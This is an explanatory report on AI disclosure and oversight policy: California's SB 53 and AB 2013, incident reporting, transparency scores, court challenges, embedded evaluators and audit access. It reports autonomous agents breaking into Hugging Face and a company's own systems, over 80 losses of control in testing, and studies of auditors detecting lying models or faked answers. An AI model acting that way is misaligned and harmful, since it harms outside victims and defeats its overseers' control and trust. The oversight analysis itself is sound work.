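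A federal law could also weaken the state ones. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Senate draft from September would override state AI laws more broadly. However, if a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the state to let developers comply by following the federal rule.

### What did the legal duties change?

Most of what the public knows about the incident came out without a reporting law.

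| Information | How it emerged | Legal duty behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | Apparently none in the US |
| The incident, as reported to the EU | OpenAI's notice to the AI Office | The EU's AI Act |
| OpenAI missed warning signs in May | OpenAI's report of 26 August | None |
| How the agents behaved | METR and Redwood's analysis | None |
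| More than 80 losses of control in testing, according to the state | California's investigation and lawsuit | The attorney general's general powers |

OpenAI would probably have come forward even without a law. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI had a strong reason to speak before its victim could identify it. But after autonomous agents hijacked a German website in an earlier incident in May, the public learned of OpenAI's connection only when Reuters reported it in September, according to Mission Local.

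A legal duty therefore probably matters most for incidents with no outside victim, or with one who never finds out who was responsible. Given the figure of more than 80, there are probably many such incidents. The state obtained that figure by investigating OpenAI, which it did only because one incident had become famous.

The incident led to safety improvements, but they don't seem to have depended on reporting either. OpenAI paused part of its training, isolated its tests more strictly and began requiring automated monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. When a severe alert comes in, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company had good reason to make these changes because its agents had broken into its own research systems as well as someone else's.

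A broader reporting duty might have helped earlier. In late May, OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If the law had required a report within 15 days, it would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The state probably would have done little with the report, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what happened and explain it to a senior colleague or a lawyer. The people who handled the problem in early July might then have understood it. Water utilities seem to have improved for much the same reason when they had to report their violations to customers.

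This is speculative, and the duty would also have made engineers spend time on reports about harmless glitches. Arnold and Llerena suggest a very short first notice, with more time for the details, so that a company can deal with the problem before writing it up in full. They also want the authorities to have the power to investigate, since nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

SB 53 may have had effects that outsiders can't see. Companies may have written more careful frameworks because they now have to follow them, and employees may have raised concerns they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The first yearly summaries, due from 2027, will cover incident reports and whistleblower reports. They should show how many incidents developers reported to California, but not how many developers decided were too minor to report.

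## When does disclosure fail to make a system safer?

California passed a narrower AI transparency law, AB 2013, a year before SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this law to illustrate three ways a disclosure rule can fail. The rule can require information that doesn't serve its purpose, it can be impossible to enforce, or companies can comply without changing anything that matters.

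### California's training-data law

Supporters of AB 2013 hoped it would help people choose between AI products. Some also expected it to reduce bias and false answers, and to protect personal data and copyrighted work. The law lists 12 topics that a developer's summary of its training data must cover, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information.

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on one of her drawings. The company's summary may tell her roughly where and when it got its images, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). She would need a way to submit the drawing and learn whether it was in the data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires companies to provide one.

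Summaries of training data are of little use for judging a system's safety, because a developer can correct for lopsided data during training or end up with a biased model despite balanced data. Someone worried that a chatbot gives wrong medical doses would learn much more from a test of its answers.

Some of the vagueness came from amendments. After companies objected that the bill was unworkable and threatened trade secrets, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the amount of data as a range.

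Enforcement of California's AI training data transparency law, AB 2013, is weak. The law doesn't put any agency in charge, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By comparison, fines for breaking the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. As of January 2026, California had not yet enforced AB 2013, though its justice department had asked for money to do so (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*).

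The state would also struggle to tell whether a summary was true. Questioning a model can't establish whether its developer paid for the data or had people's consent. Food labels are much easier to check, yet American regulators have largely stopped checking them. In 1994 the FDA tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later abandoned such tests.

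A disclosure law can backfire even when companies obey it. When food companies had to start labelling sesame as an allergen, some added sesame to products that hadn't contained it and listed it as an ingredient, because this was easier than guaranteeing that no trace had got in. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer foods to choose from.

Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure law have one clear aim, a standard form, and an agency with enough money to enforce it. They also want disclosures to serve journalists, researchers and others who can interpret them for the public. The rule that made water utilities report to their customers met several of these conditions, and violations fell. Legislators could therefore fix most of AB 2013's faults by redrafting it, but checking claims about training data is a technical problem that redrafting won't solve.

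### Can compliance data measure safety?

Incident reports are more directly related to safety than training-data summaries are, but they can still mislead. For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their mileage and each disengagement, meaning each time the car's automation switched off or the human driver took over. The distance driven between disengagements was a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company could increase it by choosing easier roads, or by telling its drivers to intervene less often, which might make the testing more dangerous.

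Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often make the mistake of comparing deployed AI systems using data that companies collected to satisfy a regulator or to spot faults.

In an invented example, a chatbot company with 600 million users reports 300 serious incidents, and a smaller one with 30 million users reports 30. The larger company has ten times as many reports but half as many per user. If the larger company detects half of its incidents and the smaller one detects only 5%, both had 600 incidents, and the smaller company's users faced 20 times the risk.

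Lin and colleagues think compliance data can support a comparison if the evaluators first answer several questions in what they call an evaluation contract. The evaluators establish whether the events they count reflect the kind of safety they care about, how many chances each system had to fail, and which users and conditions the claim covers. They also establish how each company detects and classifies events, and who had access to the data and chose the comparison. The insurers' study of Waymo addressed many of these questions by using the company's mileage and excluding crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report.

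Nobody has yet tested the proposed evaluation contract. Incident reports can still serve as a warning system, since one report of a new kind of failure can justify an investigation even if nobody can calculate a rate. But regulators who also want to compare products need to decide what to count before the products go on sale. If a company never recorded how many people asked for medical advice, nobody can reconstruct the figure later.

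### What do transparency scores show?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with one point for each yes. The questions cover how the developer built the model, what it can do, and how people use it.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
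| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the StarCoder project) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) |

In 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves, but for the 2024 edition they asked developers to submit it. The average developer published new information on about 17 of the questions, so part of the rise in scores was a real response to the index. The 2025 average isn't directly comparable, but some developers disclose little. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores that year, at 14 each.

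A high score on the index doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a developer can earn the same point for publishing alarming test results as for publishing reassuring ones. Shen and colleagues also find it unclear whether each of the index's questions about data is meant to improve privacy, protect copyright or achieve something else. The index is more useful for showing what outsiders can't assess at all, such as the effects of most models after release.

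### What does disclosure cost?

A detailed account of how someone got past a chatbot's safeguards can teach other people to do it. In ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and publishes the details once there has been time to fix it. That works less well for AI, because developers often can't remove a weakness completely, and they can't update copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to share the technical details only with the authorities and other developers, but it isn't a good reason to hide that the failure happened.

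Companies also worry that disclosure will help competitors. xAI argues that even a partial list of its data sources would show rivals what to collect. California replies that the company hasn't identified any trade secret that the law would make it publish. Both could be right, since a summary vague enough to protect every secret may also be too vague to help anyone else.

Fear of lawsuits makes disclosures even vaguer. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a copyright case, which could cost it far more than a $2,500 penalty. In its AB 2013 summary, Google says that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which doesn't reveal how much, if any, they contain. Shen and colleagues consider Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three they discuss, but they don't think any is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

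Fear of disclosure can also affect what employees write to one another. In 2008 General Motors gave employees a presentation that listed dozens of words to avoid in internal documents, including "defect" and "dangerous". The US car safety regulator published the presentation in 2014, when it fined the company $35 million for being slow to report a faulty ignition switch that killed more than 100 people. Engineers had known for years that something was wrong with the switch. Nobody knows how much avoiding such words contributed to the delay, but employees are less likely to act on a danger if their colleagues can't describe it as one.

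Aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report quickly and in good faith. But protecting them from all lawsuits would be a mistake, because people harmed by a chatbot may have no other way to get compensation or find out what the company knew.

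Paperwork also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $100,000 report would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $1 million a year, but only 0.001% for one that earned $10 billion. AB 2013 applies to developers of any size, although a summary as short as OpenAI's must be fairly cheap to write. SB 53 spares smaller developers by covering only the most expensive models. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, but small companies can also harm their users, for example by sharing users' conversations with outside firms.

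### Can the government make a company disclose?

Companies can challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The result often depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it has a compelling reason for the rule and that the rule goes no further than necessary. Few laws pass this test. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, is easier to satisfy. The most relaxed test covers plain facts about a product, which the government can require a company to disclose if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and doesn't burden the company too heavily.

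In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found this requirement probably unconstitutional. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports would have made companies take positions on politically disputed subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

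xAI now makes a similar argument against AB 2013. The state replies that facts about training data help people choose a product, which it calls "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). On 4 March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

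xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

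The Knight Institute, which litigates for freedom of expression, supports California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI, and that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about products.

In November, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the state's disclosure rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

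Lawfare warns that court rulings on disclosure laws are becoming less predictable, and that the wording of these laws matters more than many legislators realise. The rulings so far suggest that a law is safest from legal challenge when it requires definite facts, such as the date of an incident or the result of a specified test. A law that made a developer explain what counts as harmful speech would be much easier to challenge. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk probably fall in between, because they combine test results with the company's opinions. Definite facts are also the easiest for outsiders to check.

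### Assessors inside AI companies

Developers can't publish much of the information that would show whether a model is safe, because it would help attackers or is commercially valuable. The main remedy is third-party verification, in which an outsider examines the confidential evidence and tells the public whether it supports the developer's claims.

Until recently, outsiders usually had limited access and depended on the company's goodwill. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). Only three outside researchers worked in OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days and seven agreed questions, and they couldn't question the main model involved.

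In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's terms are in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI's are in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
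| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

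METR and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, are also assessing OpenAI. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion. Apollo argued in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that outsiders needed the same access as employees, but it accepted less access two months later.

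Apollo secured the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This matters because a report of no problems could mean that there were none, or that the assessors weren't allowed to look in the right place.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR, an outside group with access to the confidential figures, calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much it left out.

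Brinsa complains that redactions left the public with METR's verdict but not the evidence for it. Redactions don't always matter that much, though. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which reviewed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked in the text. Such a statement is an easy safeguard to add, and every assessor should have the right to make one.

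An assessor also has to be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants, and thinks METR has too few people for the job. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

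These are fair criticisms, though it would be hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no friends at the companies that build them. METR has publicly corrected Anthropic's wording, which is some evidence that it can be critical. A law could do more to protect assessors by guaranteeing their access and having someone other than the developer choose them.

The assessors also need to examine more than the model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which mainly examines a system's results, from assurance, which also examines how people built and managed it. Assurance might have caught the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The method revealed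 problems specific to each system, but Kim and colleagues haven't shown that fixing such problems improves outcomes.

### How much access does an audit need?

Auditors usually ask to see more of a model's internal workings, and companies usually resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much this access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's depth of access to a model, number of queries, and size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

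For the first task, the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 simple models they had trained themselves. Extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model, so an outsider could do this kind of audit fairly well by querying the model through an ordinary connection.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, as a company might do to make a biased model look fair. Seeing inside the model was decisive here, as one would expect, because an auditor who sees only the answers has to trust that they are real.

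In the third task, the auditors had to tell when four large language models were lying. They did better once they could see the first of a model's internal layers, but seeing more layers added little. Extra queries and computing power helped modestly. When the auditors faced kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, more access didn't always help, but more computing power still did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can negotiate over access. If a company won't reveal a model's internal workings, an auditor might accept more queries instead. But the second task suggests that this would be a bad trade if the company might be cheating. The experiments are limited because the models in the first two tasks were far simpler than a chatbot, and because the researchers trained their auditors using right answers that real auditors usually don't know. Other methods might also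 achieve more with the same access.

None of these experiments covers the kind of access that would have mattered most in the Hugging Face case. The investigators needed to know who had seen the warnings and how those people responded, and that information was in OpenAI's messages and its employees' memories.

### Who can stop a known danger?

Suppose METR's staff at Anthropic find that a model is dangerous. They can warn the company and publish their findings, but they can't stop the release or withdraw the model. If Anthropic disagrees with them, or agrees but fears losing customers to a competitor, it can still offer the model, and users will face the danger despite the disclosure.

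Vioxx stayed on sale for about three and a half years after the FDA published the worrying trial data. Congress later gave the agency the powers it had lacked, but officials don't always use them. For example, fines for missing trial results have gone uncollected.

American officials have even less power over chatbots, and the export rules they used against Fable 5 in June may not apply. Anthropic has since told Governor Newsom that it favours letting the state seek court orders against seriously dangerous models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Such a power would give outside assessors' findings much more force, because a state lawyer could take them to a judge. The lawyer would still have to decide to bring the case, probably against a large company and before anyone had been hurt.
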